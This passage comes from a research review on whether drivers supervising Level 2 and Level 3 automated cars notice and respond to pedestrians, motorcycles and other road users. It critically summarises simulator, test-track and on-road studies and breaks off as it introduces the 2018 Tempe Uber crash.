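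As in Delft, participants seem to have recognised things that the eye tracker did not record them looking at. In the manual drive, they looked at 4.15 billboards on average and recognised 4.43. If they recognised 51% of the billboards they looked at, that accounts for about two of the 4.43, and the eye tracker recorded no fixation on the other two or so. Participants wrongly claimed to have seen only 9% of the logos that had not appeared, so guessing explains few of these cases. They may have read the logos in peripheral vision or in glances shorter than 150 milliseconds, which the researchers did not count.

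The billboard results do not show that automation makes drivers more aware of road users. Billboards are large, stationary and irrelevant to the driving, and no other vehicles were present in the 500 metres before each one. The researchers suggest that attention to such objects could delay drivers when they need to take control, but the experiment did not test this and contained no hazard that drivers could miss.

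Billboards also explain little of the fall in time spent looking at the road and mirrors. The car took about 18 seconds to cover the 500 metres before each billboard, or three minutes for all ten. Over those three minutes alone, a fall from 65% to 42% would be about 40 seconds, yet people spent only 3 more seconds looking at billboards. They may have been looking at the scenery or inside the car, but the results do not show where.

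### Looking outside is not the same as watching the road

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 people driving a Level 3 car in a simulator through rural, suburban and motorway scenes. The share of time they spent looking outside did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving (p = 0.51). This appears to contradict the earlier finding that automation draws the eyes away from driving, but these drivers had no film or game to occupy them, and the car repeatedly asked them to take over.

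The two experiments may disagree only because the researchers defined the viewing areas differently. Jalal Eddine and colleagues counted the road and mirrors, so a driver who turned from the road to the scenery counted as looking away from the driving. Cai and colleagues combined the road with the landscape on both sides, so the same driver counted as still looking outside. Drivers in their experiment could have shifted much of their gaze from the road to the scenery without changing the result. The result also does not show whether drivers looked at the pedestrians and vehicles that mattered, because the researchers did not record individual road users.

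Where people looked inside the car changed more clearly. During automated driving, they spent about 1.6 times as much of their time as in manual driving looking at a tablet that showed what the car was doing, and about a third as much looking at the speedometer. Cai and colleagues write that people paid more attention to the surroundings in manual mode, but their own comparison of the two modes does not support this.

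When the car asked people to take over, the share of time they spent looking outside was about a third lower than during automated driving, and the share spent looking at the tablet was more than five times as high. They had to find out about the traffic just as the display was drawing their gaze. A supervising driver at Level 2 may get no such request, so this pattern does not apply directly to Level 2, but it shows how strongly a car's display can influence where people look.

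### More vehicles, roadworks and cruise control

Only one of the gaze studies here varied the traffic. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) analysed the gaze of 29 people on a simulated highway. Its companion paper, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), describes three levels of complexity. The simplest had 37 vehicles on the whole route, and the other two had 80. The most complex also had three zones of roadworks.

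Heavier traffic did not measurably widen the side-to-side spread of drivers' gaze, which should have increased if they were checking more vehicles around them. The share of time they spent looking at the centre of the road did not change significantly either. Only the vertical spread of gaze changed, and it increased with the roadworks, not with the number of vehicles alone. Its standard deviation was 6.5° with both 37 and 80 vehicles, and 7.2° with 80 vehicles and roadworks.

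The spread of drivers' gaze does not show whether they kept track of the additional vehicles. It measures how widely their eyes move, not what they look at. A driver can have the same spread of gaze while looking briefly at ten cars or repeatedly at two, and the spread could stay the same even if the driver checked entirely different road users.

The drivers could switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked. It controls speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, but the driver still steers. With it on, people looked at the centre of the road 75.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% with it off, and the horizontal spread of their gaze fell from 8.7° to 7.3°. Halin and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Louw and Merat, in which gaze spread out more under Level 2 automation than in manual driving. Halin and colleagues suggest that their own drivers kept their eyes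 on the road because they had to steer. If so, gaze could spread out in a car that also steers, even though it narrowed with cruise control.

People chose when to use cruise control, however, so their wider gaze with it off may reflect the situations in which they preferred to control the speed themselves. They said they switched it off when traffic required it and at highway exits, where drivers need to look around more. They also used it about 42% of the time in the most complex drives and about 52% in the simplest.

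Halin and colleagues also gave people sums to solve during half of the drives. People's gaze spread less widely, both horizontally and vertically, while they were calculating than between sums. In the simplest traffic, the horizontal spread was 6.6° during the sums and 8.1° between them. A steady gaze on the road ahead can therefore be a sign that the driver is thinking about something else. A system that scored drivers higher for looking ahead could rate such a driver as attentive, even though they were scanning less for traffic from the side.

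### From manual driving to supervision

In manual driving, where drivers look is a useful guide to which road users matter, unless most of those around them are irrelevant. Supervision probably weakens this link, because a supervising driver has time to look at billboards and harmless pedestrians, and may not know which way the car is about to turn. Carmakers would have to measure the link again with supervising drivers before relying on it.

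Gaze is a weaker guide to whether the driver is aware of a particular road user. A relevant pedestrian the driver has never looked near deserves more concern than one the driver has looked at, but the motorcycle failures show that looking does not prove awareness. A system that combines gaze with the features of the road user can do better than a simple rule, but at 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of its judgements are wrong.

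The numbers from manual driving cannot simply be applied to supervision, because automation in the billboard experiment changed both what people looked at and how much they remembered of it. The Honda researchers' gaze results from simulated Level 2 automation cover only a single second at a standstill, so they do not settle whether the numbers apply. In a better test, people would supervise a moving car and press a button whenever they noticed a road user, as Biswas and colleagues' drivers did, and then drive the same route manually. Varying the number of harmless road users in both drives would also show whether dense traffic makes gaze a less reliable sign of awareness.

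## Whether supervising drivers act in time

A supervising driver has to brake or steer when the car fails to. Recall tests and eye tracking do not measure whether drivers do this, but researchers can measure it by letting the automation fail and recording the driver's response. A driver may respond late because they did not notice a pedestrian, noticed but misjudged whether the car and pedestrian would collide, or judged correctly but expected the car to brake.

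Even a fully attentive driver loses time by waiting for the car to brake. In the first section's example, a car travelling at 10 m/s is 40 m from the point where a pedestrian will cross its path. If the car has detected the pedestrian and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it starts braking after 1.5 seconds. Until then, it behaves like a car that has detected nothing. The driver can still stop in time by braking fully, at about 7 m/s², as late as 3.3 seconds. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes therefore has 1.8 seconds to realise that it is not slowing down and press the pedal. If the car normally brakes later and harder, at 4 m/s², only about half a second remains.

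### Half an hour of faultless driving

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed two experiments in which 76 people supervised a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. All were Volvo employees, but none worked on developing automation. For 30 minutes the car followed another car at up to 70 km/h and made almost no mistakes. The researchers had told everyone that the car could not detect some objects on the road and that they would have to step in. Sixteen read this in a short manual, and the other 60 had half an hour of training that covered this kind of failure.

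The car ahead then swerved around an object in the lane, either a filled garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. Drivers could first see the object from a crest about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car ahead soon hid it, and drivers could not see it fully until it was about 60 m, or three seconds, away. The test car did not brake or warn the driver.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. Only one of the 76 took their eyes off the road in the last two seconds. None of the drivers who crashed braked. About half of them had started to steer, and a third had not put a hand on the wheel.

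Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to time each driver's first visible sign of surprise and first steering movement. The table gives the median times before the car reached the object. The comparisons by hands and by object cover only the 60 people in the second experiment.

| Group | Surprise | Steering | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust in the car | 7.6 s before | 1.1 s before | 21 of 46 |
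| Low trust in the car | 7.3 s before | 1.9 s before | 0 of 26 |
| Hands on the wheel required | 7.5 s before | 1.3 s before | 9 of 30 |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 7.6 s before | 1.6 s before | 7 of 30 |
| Stationary car | 8.5 s before | No significant difference | 8 of 30 |
| Garbage bag | 6.5 s before | No significant difference | 8 of 30 |

### Seeing the object and waiting for the car

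Drivers who trusted the car to handle the situation showed surprise at about the same time as those who did not, but they started steering 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 16 m in that time. The similar timing of surprise suggests that the delay arose after drivers had noticed something, which fits the idea that trusting drivers were waiting for the car to act. One driver who hit the bag reported being about to steer but thinking the car would go around it.

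However, drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit an object has a reason to say they trusted the car, so the crash may have influenced the rating. The same is true of the finding that 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only that trust was associated with crashing, not that it caused the crashes. Trust alone was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 trusting drivers avoided the object.

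Some drivers may have failed to notice the object when it first appeared. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not seen it until the car ahead moved aside, although they had been looking towards it when it was visible from the crest. Among trusting drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who did not crash, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.028, threshold 0.01). Both causes may have affected the same driver. Someone who missed the first view had three seconds left instead of 11, and could easily use them up waiting for the car to act.

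Noticing the object earlier did not by itself prevent crashes. Drivers showed surprise two seconds sooner for the inflatable car than for the smaller bag, but eight of 30 people hit each object. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from noticing the object earlier.

### Reminders, hands and warnings

The researchers designed the second experiment partly to test whether drivers respond better if they must keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers with this requirement did not steer earlier, and slightly more of them crashed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 16 percentage points lower to 29 points higher with the requirement, so it could still moderately reduce or increase crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the requirement may help with other failures, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

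The car also reminded drivers to look at the road if they looked away for too long. In an earlier experiment on the same track, 30 people supervised without such reminders. More than a third of them looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car in that experiment braked by itself, so there is no comparable crash rate. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, people looked at the road 76% of the time without reminders and 93% with them. Such reminders can evidently keep a driver's eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers who received them still crashed.

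Drivers who look up at the last moment may still detect a hazard directly ahead. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people did visual tasks of various lengths before seeing a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they pressed a button for an imminent hazard. But they only had to press a button, so they had no reason to wait for the car to react, as a supervising driver might. The result is also limited to hazards ahead, and a cyclist approaching from the side may be easier to miss.

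Telling drivers clearly that they must take over seems to work much better than general instructions. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that nobody crashed when a takeover request came before the same event. Their system had let them stop supervising until it asked them to take over, and they were already driving manually when they reached the object. A Level 2 driver whose car fails silently gets no such request, but the result shows that people can avoid the object when they know they have to.

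One visible mistake by the car did not have the same effect. In the first of the two experiments, the car failed halfway through the drive and drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car eventually steered back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. They may have regained their trust in the meantime, or they may have learned only that the car sometimes drifts, which is little evidence of whether it can detect a bag.

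The test was simpler than a busy street. The object did not move, the next lane was empty, and the only other traffic was the car ahead, so drivers did not have to predict anyone's path or pick out one relevant road user among many. Some drivers also said that they were in a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% crash rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how often supervising drivers would hit pedestrians in a city.

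### Pedestrians who step into the road

A newer experiment is closer to supervising an automated car in a city because it includes road users whose paths cross the car's. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated British town at 30 mph. Each person drove manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, once in daylight and once after dark in each mode. Parked vehicles, pedestrians and stationary cyclists lined the road.

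Each drive contained six events. In one, a pedestrian crossed from the left; in another, a pedestrian crossed from the right; and in a third, an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. The other three began in the same way, but the pedestrian stopped half a metre from the road or the car waited. The automation did not respond to any of the six. The researchers had told participants that it could not detect hazards and that they had to take over to avoid a collision.

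Drivers first looked at the hazards about equally early in both modes. In one of the six events, which involved a pedestrian on the left who did not cross, they looked about half a second earlier with automation. Lee and colleagues suspect this was a chance result, because the pedestrian who did cross looked identical up to that point, and drivers showed no such difference in that event.

Drivers looked just as early when the car was driving itself, but they acted later. The table shows when they first braked or steered, relative to the moment the hazard became real, such as when the pedestrian began to cross.

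| Hazard | Manual driving | Level 2 automation | Delay with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels between 9 and 14 m during these delays. Supervising drivers also rarely acted as a precaution when a pedestrian walked towards the road and then stopped. For the pedestrian on the right, the researchers' statistical model implies that a typical driver had a 42% chance of braking or steering in manual driving after dark, but only a 5% chance with automation. Not reacting was harmless here because the pedestrian stopped, but a driver who waits to see whether a pedestrian will stop has less time to react if the pedestrian keeps walking. Drivers were much more likely to react to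 the oncoming car that waited. The model implies about a 67% chance of a reaction with automation after dark, and the difference from manual driving was not significant.

Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond, as on the test track. This explanation is weaker here because the car failed to respond to a hazard about once a minute, and participants knew it would never respond to one, whereas the car on the test track had driven faultlessly for half an hour. Participants also had another reason to wait, because they were instructed to keep the automation on as much as possible and to switch it back on after every intervention. If they braked for a pedestrian who would have stopped anyway, they would have turned it off unnecessarily.

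Part of the delay may be physical, because supervising drivers had to move their hands to the wheel or a foot to the pedal. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hussain and colleagues in which people reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. The measurement may also favour manual driving. The researchers counted any steering movement of more than 2° as a response, so some of the small corrections that people make anyway when driving manually may have counted as reactions to the hazard.

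The experiment therefore shows that drivers can look at a pedestrian equally early and still respond later, but it cannot show how much of the delay came from expectation, instructions or movement. The paper reports no collision counts, so it also does not show whether the delay led to more collisions. Drivers may also look at a pedestrian without recognising the danger, as the motorcycle failures in the previous section showed.

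### A car that steers towards one of two motorcycles

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested a silent failure in denser traffic. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and supervised a car on a rural road. In each drive of about 100 seconds, the car overtook nine slower road users while five vehicles came the other way. The traffic included two motorcycles, and the automation was programmed to steer into the path of one and pass the other safely.

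Each participant experienced this failure in all eight automated drives, for a total of 192 failures. The position of the threatened motorcycle varied, so participants could not learn where to expect it. They could steer but not brake or accelerate, because the car kept a fixed speed of 50 km/h.

The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and automation. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver felt the automation's forces. In traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. With shared control, drivers reacted faster (by 1.33 standard deviations) and kept a larger minimum time to collision (by 0.35).

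The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how it was measured. The researchers counted a reaction under shared control when the driver's force on the wheel began to oppose the automation's, and under traded control when control passed to the driver. Time to collision does not depend on these definitions, so the longer time under shared control is better evidence of a larger safety margin, although the difference was small.

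The researchers designed the experiment to measure how much control and responsibility drivers felt they had, so the paper gives no collision counts or reaction times in seconds. It therefore does not show how often drivers failed to protect the motorcyclist. The researchers also did not vary the amount of traffic or test whether drivers had noticed each motorcycle.

Higher ratings of control from drivers went with slower reactions, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible explanation they offer is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. One participant also mentioned feeling less responsible in light traffic. This is only one comment, but it suggests that quiet roads may carry a risk of their own if they make drivers feel less responsible.

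### Watching for danger for forty minutes

In the experiments described so far, drivers had to notice a hazard and decide to take control from the car. Asking them to press a button when they notice a hazard removes the second step. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. As the drive went on, people reacted more slowly and detected fewer hazards, with 30% fewer detected at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

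This decline is unlikely to have happened because participants expected the car to cope, since they only had to report what they saw. Their ability or willingness to detect hazards must have changed. A follow-up experiment by the same laboratory helps to distinguish between the two and also tests what happens when drivers have more vehicles to check.

In the follow-up, 60 students (average age 20) supervised a car travelling at 60 mph along a straight road in fog. The car passed vehicles waiting at intersections, each visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 was dangerous because its front stuck out 38 cm into the car's lane, and the students had to press a button when they saw a dangerous one.

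Half the students passed a vehicle every two seconds and the other half every four seconds. In each group, the vehicles alternated between left and right for half the students and appeared on a random side for the rest. Students detected a smaller share of the dangerous vehicles when vehicles came more often and when the side was random. Across all conditions combined, detections fell over the drive, mostly between the first and second ten minutes.

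False alarms fell too, so students had become more reluctant to press the button. This was at least partly a sensible adjustment, since dangerous vehicles had been about twice as common during practice. But their sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones, also declined, which reluctance alone would not cause. Sensitivity was lower when vehicles came more often.

These results are the most direct evidence here that extra harmless road users make supervision harder, but the researchers doubled how many vehicles the students had to check per minute, not how many were in view. At 60 mph, vehicles that appear every two seconds are about 54 m apart, and because of the fog the students never saw two at once, so they did not have to track several road users or find one in a crowd. They also had much less time to examine each vehicle than a driver in clear weather normally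 would.

Researchers disagree about why performance declines. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, argue that supervising on a monotonous road demands so little that attention drifts. Greenlee and colleagues argue that sustained monitoring is so demanding that it exhausts the driver's attention. Some additional traffic should help drivers stay attentive if they have too little to do, but worsen their performance if they already have too much.

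Students performed worse when they had more vehicles to check, which supports the overload explanation. But even the easier condition presented 15 vehicles a minute, so it did not test performance on a nearly empty road. Drivers may well be underloaded on a quiet motorway and overloaded at a busy junction. In the follow-up, detections fell by 20% in the most demanding condition and 6% in the least demanding one, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the study did not show that performance declined faster when the task was harder.

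Manual drivers also lose attention over time, so a decline during supervision does not by itself show that automation caused it. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Greenlee and colleagues that compared manual and automated driving over 40 minutes. Overall detection did not differ significantly, but it declined more steeply with automation, and supervising drivers became more likely to raise false alarms. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a study of four production cars (a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac) in which vigilance also declined more with Level 2 automation than in manual driving. The results varied considerably between the cars, which suggests that the design of the system matters.

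Short experiments may overestimate how well people supervise. The drives in Lee and colleagues' experiment lasted about nine minutes and those in George and colleagues' less than two, and hazards were frequent in both. In the laboratory experiment with moving dots, people missed far more failures when failures were rare. A driver whose car has handled a hundred crossings correctly may therefore be less likely to catch its next error than the participants in these short drives were.

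### When traffic blocks the way out

Heavy traffic can also make a collision harder to avoid without changing what the driver perceives. On the test track, all 55 drivers who avoided the object steered, and only six of them also braked. They could steer around it because the next lane was empty, but on a busy road that lane may contain another car.

Heavy traffic can lead to a crash even when the driver sees and responds to an object just as early as in light traffic, because other cars can block the way around it. Suppose a driver travelling at 70 km/h responds 1.2 seconds before reaching a stationary object, when it is 23 m away. Moving 2 m to the side takes about one second at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², so the driver can just steer around it. If another car blocks the next lane, the driver has to brake instead. Stopping takes 27 m at a deceleration of 7 m/s², so the car hits the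 object at about 26 km/h.

In motorway simulator experiments on Level 3 takeovers, drivers have generally taken longer to respond to a takeover request, come closer to a collision and crashed more often with traffic around them than on an empty road. These results show that dense traffic makes takeovers more dangerous, but not that drivers failed to perceive the hazard, because traffic that blocks the next lane can cause crashes and close calls by itself.

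Blocked lanes affect reaction time less, but reaction time doesn't measure perception alone either. A driver who sees the obstacle immediately may take another second to check the mirrors before deciding whether to brake or change lanes. A Level 3 driver returning from another task also has to find out where the surrounding vehicles are, and people in the recall experiments wanted more time to do this in dense traffic. A driver supervising at Level 2 should already know where those vehicles are, so the delay could be shorter.

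Drivers may also perceive the obstacle correctly but misjudge their escape routes because they are wrong about where other road users are. In the motorway clips described earlier, participants often remembered a nearby car in a lane that was free, although some of these may have been errors of memory rather than perception. A driver who wrongly believes that the next lane is blocked may brake when steering would have worked, and one who overlooks a car there may swerve into it.

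The supervision experiments in this section do not show how much each of these effects matters. The test track had no surrounding traffic, and George and colleagues used the same amount of traffic in every drive. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes another experiment without traffic and lists this among the reasons its participants may have noticed failures sooner than people would on real roads. Repeated failures and few visual distractions may also have helped, although the lack of motion and vehicle sounds in the simulator could have slowed the participants down.

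An experiment could vary where the additional road users are, to separate their effect on drivers' perception from their effect on the space available to steer away. In one condition, the next lane and the pavement would be empty. In another, many pedestrians would walk along the pavement, giving the driver more to see without blocking the next lane. In a third, vehicles would fill the next lane and the pavement would be empty. If the pedestrians alone delayed drivers' first response to a cyclist crossing ahead, that would suggest a problem with perception or attention. If drivers responded equally early in all three conditions but crashed more often when the next lane was full, the lack of an escape route would be the more likely cause of the extra crashes.

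## Evidence from public roads and crash investigations

Researchers cannot make a car steer towards a motorcyclist on a public road to see whether the driver steps in, as they can in a simulator. On-road studies therefore measure attention indirectly, through what drivers remember, how fast they respond to a tone or which way their heads point. Crash investigators see real failures, but only those that ended in a collision.

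### A pink bear on the highway

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, tested how well supervising drivers notice the vehicles around them. In *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), people drove a Mercedes with Level 2 automation for an hour. Another car overtook them three times with an oversized pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket on its back. Each time, the bear stayed in view for about 30 seconds, two to three vehicle lengths ahead. All the drives were in light traffic on a Maryland interstate.

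Afterwards, a researcher asked participants whether they had seen anything odd about the vehicles in front of them. Those who mentioned a bear or a toy then had to say how many times they had seen it.

*Drivers New to Automated Assists More Often Missed a Giant Teddy Bear* (Schrader, 2021) describes a study of 31 drivers. Eleven regularly used Level 2 automation in their own cars and drove with it on during the study. The other 20 were new to it, and half of them drove with it on and half with it off. Overall, 23 people recalled the bear, and seven of them knew that it had appeared three times. Almost all the regular users recalled it. More than twice as many newcomers using automation missed it as drivers in either of the other groups.

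Only two splits of the eight misses fit this description. In both, one of the 11 regular users missed the bear. Among the newcomers, either five of the ten using automation and two of the ten driving manually missed it, or six and one did. If automation made no difference to newcomers, a gap at least as large as five against two would occur by chance about one time in three, and a gap at least as large as six against one about one time in 17. The result is therefore at most suggestive evidence that automation made newcomers more likely to miss the bear.

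Kelley Blue Book's *Study* suggests that newcomers might notice less with automation because they rely on the system too much. Mueller and colleagues think the reason may instead be that supervising an unfamiliar system takes up attention drivers would otherwise give to the road. The recall figures fit both explanations.

The effect of familiarity is even less certain, because no regular users drove with the automation off. Mueller and colleagues conclude that automation gave familiar drivers an advantage, but people who buy and regularly use such systems may notice more than other drivers even when driving manually. The researchers also excluded five people who kept switching the automation off when they should have been using it, some of whom may have been the most cautious supervisors.

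### Why the bear was not a hazard

The car carrying the bear normally stayed in the next lane and did not cross the participant's path, so the bear was not a collision-relevant road user. Mueller and colleagues call its appearances "salient, but non-hazardous". On seven of the 93 passes, the car moved across in front of the participant to drop back in the free lane on the other side. That made its path collision-relevant, but the researchers did not test whether participants noticed the manoeuvre.

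A driver who is about to change lanes needs to know where the overtaking car is and how fast it is going. Remembering the toy bear on the back of that car does not show that a driver knew either, and a driver who kept track of both could still have forgotten the bear by the end of the drive. The bear was also far easier to notice than most hazards. It was in view for about a minute and a half in total, whereas a cyclist at a junction may be visible for only a few seconds and looks like many other cyclists. Missing the bear therefore suggests that a driver paid little attention to nearby vehicles, but recalling it is only weak evidence that the driver would have noticed the cyclist.

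People who recalled the bear better also reported more episodes of mind wandering. Recall may therefore reflect spare attention, which lets people both daydream and notice unusual objects, rather than attention to driving. In the simulator experiment with billboards, people likewise remembered more irrelevant objects when the car drove itself.

The researchers also asked participants which landmarks they had passed. Newcomers using automation, the group that most often missed the bear, scored 75%, compared with 61% for newcomers driving manually. But 80% of the newcomers using automation already knew the route fairly well, compared with 40% of those driving manually, so the higher score does not show that automation helped them notice landmarks.

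The eye-movement results are more consistent. In ordinary stretches of the drive, without the bear, people who later answered both bear questions correctly spent 6.2% of their time looking to the right of the road ahead or to the sides, compared with 3.5% for those who missed the bear. The difference is less than a second in every half minute, but it fits the idea that drivers who scan more widely learn more about the traffic around them.

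### What drivers learn from using automation

Experience may free up attention, but drivers do not necessarily direct it to the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that, in a month-long study of Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat when using it than when driving unassisted. The institute's president, David Harkey, compares this to training, since drivers learn to nudge the steering wheel if the system counts that as proof of attention.

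Another month-long study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. Over the month, they learned to respond faster to the car's attention reminders, so fewer reminders escalated. But they also triggered more first reminders and spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. A driver who responds quickly to a reminder may therefore have learned how the reminders work, and may be paying less attention to traffic.

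### Supervision takes more effort than it seems to

*On-road Assessment of Driver Workload and Awareness in Automated Vehicles* (Stapel, 2021) describes an experiment that measured how demanding supervision is in quiet and busy traffic. Sixteen people drove a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways, both manually and with Autopilot. Eight had plenty of experience with Autopilot, and eight had never used driving automation.

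Participants drove on the eastern part of Amsterdam's ring road, which has many entrances and exits, and on a straight motorway between two towns. The ring road had about 14 vehicles per kilometre of lane, compared with eight or nine on the straight road. While driving, they heard a tone every few seconds and pressed a button on their finger as soon as they could. A slower response means the driving left less attention to spare. After each drive, they also rated their workload, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100%.

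| Road and mode | Reaction time, experienced users | Reaction time, newcomers | Rated workload, experienced users | Rated workload, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, automation | 548 ms | 532 ms | 24% | 43% |
| Ring road, manual | 491 ms | 460 ms | 48% | 43% |
| Straight road, automation | 379 ms | 451 ms | 10% | 25% |
| Straight road, manual | 386 ms | 420 ms | 32% | 30% |

Drivers responded more slowly on the ring road than on the straight road, by about 125 milliseconds under automation and about 70 in manual driving. Complex traffic therefore still affected them when the car steered and controlled its speed. On average, they responded 38 milliseconds more slowly with automation than without it. This slowdown was 64 milliseconds on the ring road and 13 on the straight road, but the difference between the roads fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

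Experienced users, however, rated automated driving as 23 percentage points less demanding than manual driving, while newcomers noticed almost no difference. Stapel warns that people who underestimate the effort of supervising may take on other tasks, believing they have attention to spare.

Drivers more likely responded slowly because they were working harder to watch both the car and the traffic than because they were drowsy or losing interest. They did not report being sleepier with automation, their responses did not slow down during the drives, and the delay was largest on the busier road. These results fit the view that sustained monitoring is demanding, but each automated stretch lasted only about ten minutes, which is too short to rule out boredom on a long trip.

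The 38-millisecond delay is tiny, equal to about a metre of travel at 90 km/h, and drivers were responding to a tone, not a hazard. If they had less attention to spare because they were watching the traffic, they may also have been more aware of it. The experiment did not test whether they had noticed any particular vehicle.

It is also unclear how much of the extra demand came from the number of vehicles. The ring road had entrances, exits and merging traffic that the straight road lacked, and the researchers found no correlation between traffic density and reaction time on either road. Changing lanes was the clearest source of demand, slowing responses by about a quarter of a second, but the researchers left lane changes out of the main comparison.

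Participants had a safety instructor beside them and experimenters in the back, and were repeatedly told to stay attentive. The results therefore show what supervision involves for people who take it seriously. A British government evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, reports that drivers are less attentive and have lower situation awareness at Level 2 than when driving manually. The two findings can both be true if attentive supervision is hard work and many drivers do less of it than they should.

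### Head movements over two months

Stapel also analysed part of a longer Dutch study in which people used a car for everyday trips, with no experimenter present. They drove manually for a month and could then use automation for two months. Cameras recorded which way their heads were pointing.

On motorways, drivers turned their heads from side to side least when they used adaptive cruise control alone. When they also used automated steering, the amount of turning did not differ from manual driving. The thesis summary describes head movement as smaller during automation in general, but the detailed analysis is the better guide because it separates the two systems.

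During the first six weeks with automated steering and speed control, drivers' up-and-down head movement increased, and their side-to-side movement tended to increase. They may have started checking the traffic and instruments more, or looking at their phones more, but it is impossible to tell which from head movements alone. Stapel could not use head direction to classify what drivers were looking at because it was not accurate enough without eye direction.

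The statistical analysis covered only three drivers because much of the data was missing or inaccessible. Researchers could use this approach to track changes in supervision over months, but three drivers are too few to show how drivers in general change.

### What happens around a collision warning

Forward collision warnings, which sound when a car calculates that it may hit something ahead, let researchers find risky moments in everyday driving without waiting for crashes. One team watched video of 1,429 such warnings, recorded over 27,000 miles by 14 Tesla owners (13 of them men), and judged how dangerous each situation had been.

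| Judgement | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Crash possible and imminent | 2.3% |
| Crash possible but not imminent | 7.8% |
| Crash unlikely | 66.7% |
| No relevant vehicle in the road | 22.2% |

About 33 warnings came when a crash was imminent, or roughly one every 800 miles. Drivers looked at the road about 20% more just before the warnings than earlier, and this increase began up to ten seconds ahead. Many had apparently looked up before the warning, perhaps because they had noticed a problem themselves. When a crash was imminent, glances at the mirrors rose by 23% after the warning, which suggests that drivers were checking whether they could change lanes. After less serious warnings, they looked inside the car more, possibly to find out why the warning had sounded.

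These results describe only the general area where people looked, such as the road, the mirrors or the inside of the car, so they do not show whether a driver had seen the vehicle that set off the warning. The published analysis also omits whether Autopilot was on, so it cannot show whether supervising drivers behaved differently from those driving manually.

The team recorded what kind of road the car was on and where the nearest vehicles were. Almost two thirds of the warnings involved a vehicle ahead in the same lane. But the team did not report how many road users were nearby, so the data provide only limited, indirect evidence about traffic density. On the fastest roads, where the limit is typically 65 mph, cars were travelling at only 35 mph on average before a warning. Many of these warnings may have come in slow, heavy traffic, but we cannot tell whether such traffic was riskier without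 knowing how much time drivers spent in it.

The same problem arises with distraction. Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, used recordings of 37 people who drove other cars for over 2,200 hours and received 2,033 warnings. The original analysts had labelled drivers as distracted in 79 of these cases, or about 4%. Distraction would have been unrelated to the warnings if drivers were distracted for 4% of all their driving, but if they were distracted for only 1% of it, warnings would have been about four times as frequent when they were distracted.

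Biswas and colleagues linked drivers' gaze to individual vehicles, which the Tesla analysis did not do. For 60 of the warnings, observers marked when the driver was looking at the most important vehicle. The researchers assumed that a driver who looks away expects that vehicle to continue at its last observed speed. For example, a driver who looks down while the car ahead is travelling at 60 km/h would still expect 60 km/h after it has slowed to 40. This is a plausible model of how someone loses track of a road user, but the researchers did not measure what the drivers believed. They also chose these 60 cases to include many distracted drivers and dangerous situations, so the cases do not show how often either occurs.

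### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a car that would eventually drive without supervision, but at this stage an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The operator therefore had the same task as a supervising driver, although she did it as a job.

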